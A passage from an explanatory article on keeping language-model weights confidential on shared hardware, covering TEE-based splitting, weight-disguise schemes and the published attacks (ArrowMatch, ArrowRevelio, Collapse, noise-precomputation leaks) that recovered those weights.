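W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a list of numbers that describes a pattern, and σ is the pattern's strength. In large language models, the strengths fall quickly. If they were 100, 40, 3 and 1, the first two patterns would account for

(100² + 40²) / (100² + 40² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 99.9%

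of the table's total squared size. SLIP keeps a few strong patterns on a secure computer or in a TEE and leaves the many weak ones to the ordinary hardware. It describes itself as the first technique of its kind that is both practical and provably secure. A useful test would be to fill the gap with the strongest patterns from a related public model, as Zhang and colleagues did with layers.

### Disguised weights

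A second group of designs gives the graphics processor all the large weight tables in disguised form. The TEE keeps the key to the disguise and corrects the results. Suppose a tiny model has two columns of weights, (3, 4) and (5, 12). The TEE multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 10, then swaps them, so the graphics processor receives (50, 120) and (6, 8).

For the input (1, 2), the graphics processor calculates

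1 × 50 + 2 × 120 = 290 and 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22

The TEE divides these by 10 and 2 and swaps them back, which gives 11 and 29, the same results the original weights would give. The correction takes two divisions here, and in a real model it takes far less work than the multiplications.

In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found the weakness in such schemes. If each column is pictured as an arrow, scaling changes its length and swapping changes its place in the table, but neither changes its direction. Training on private data also changes the directions very little. An attacker can therefore match (6, 8) to a column of the public model that is close to (3, 4), because the two point in nearly the same direction. The attacker then estimates the original lengths from the public model and adjusts them using a small number of the protected model's answers.

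This attack, ArrowMatch, defeated all five schemes they tested. The stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as with the whole model hidden, against 1.70 times with no protection. Wang and colleagues then proposed a better disguise, ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret arrow to every column:

new column = p × old column + q × v

The secret arrow v is the same for the whole table, while p and q vary from column to column. This changes the directions but adds little work for the TEE, which has to calculate the effect of only one extra arrow. ArrowMatch then did hardly better than an attack on a fully hidden model. Wang and colleagues also argued that breaking ArrowCloak amounted to solving Learning with Errors, which cryptographers believe is hard.

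Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026. They showed that its security argument ran in the wrong direction, because it rewrote ArrowCloak to look like the hard problem without showing that breaking ArrowCloak would also solve that problem. Their attack uses the fact that every column contains the same secret arrow. If that arrow points along the first axis, for example, the disguise changes only the first number in each column, so an attacker can ignore that number and compare the others. In general, the attacker uses standard mathematics to find the direction that the columns share and removes it.

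Their attack, ArrowRevelio, needs no outputs from the protected model. It matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly, and the rebuilt classifiers gave the same output as the originals for 94.4 to 99.5% of test inputs. Adding secret arrows made the copies worse. Raising the number from 64 to 512 reduced agreement on one classifier from about 96% to 48%, but the attack still matched nearly every column. The extra arrows also gave the TEE much more to correct.

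Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) took a more general approach in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, published in September. They showed that seven published disguises are built from four basic operations: scaling columns, reordering them, changing a few weights, and adding a few shared vectors. Their attack, Collapse, compares several disguised versions of the same table of weights. The attacker can collect these versions because many schemes change the disguise from time to time as a protective measure.

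Collapse worked against all five published disguises tested and against a combination of all four operations. Its copies were about 90% accurate on average, compared with 91.1% with full access to the weights and 62.5% with none. One of the five disguises was LoRO, whose designers had reported that a thief did slightly worse against it than with no access to the weights. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights, so the tests don't show how well the attack would work on the assistant.

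### When the noise repeats

Some designs also hide the data that the TEE sends to the graphics processor. The TEE adds random noise to the numbers and later subtracts the noise's effect from the result. But calculating that effect takes as much work as doing the original multiplication inside the TEE. The TEE can save time by preparing a few noise patterns in advance and mixing them in new proportions each time.

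Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that this shortcut leaks the secret. With only ten patterns, every mixture is a combination of those ten, whatever random proportions the TEE chooses. An attacker who records enough messages can work out what the mixtures have in common and separate the noise from the data. Unlike the attacks described above, this one doesn't need a related public model.

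Saini and colleagues attacked a version of TransLinkGuard, which disguises weights by reordering them, and recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model, in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. In two other designs, SOTER and TSQP, they bypassed the hidden tests meant to show whether the graphics processor has tampered with a calculation. They also list SLIP among the designs that subtract prepared noise, but they demonstrated the confidentiality break on TransLinkGuard.

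### Whether a better disguise would be worth it

Zhou and colleagues proposed a stronger disguise that mixes both rows and columns, and it reduced the accuracy of Collapse's copies to that of an attack without any weights. They say they tested it only against the existing attack, not one adapted to the new disguise. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack its designers had in mind. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues propose another design, arguing that existing ones are either insecure or slowed by exchanging too many messages with the TEE.

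The timings support the second complaint. In Zhou's prototype, one block of a small language model took about 903 milliseconds to run with the stronger disguise. The graphics processor's calculation took less than 5 of those milliseconds, and the rest went to disguising, sending and correcting the numbers. A polished product would be faster, but it would still have to move data in and out of the TEE for every block.

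At the building firm, the model would therefore run faster and be better protected on a server with confidential graphics processors than if it were partly hidden on ordinary hardware. If it is partly hidden, the vendor has to trust both the TEE and a disguise that may be only months old. If that TEE is in an affected Intel or AMD processor, the firm can attack it through the same memory slots.
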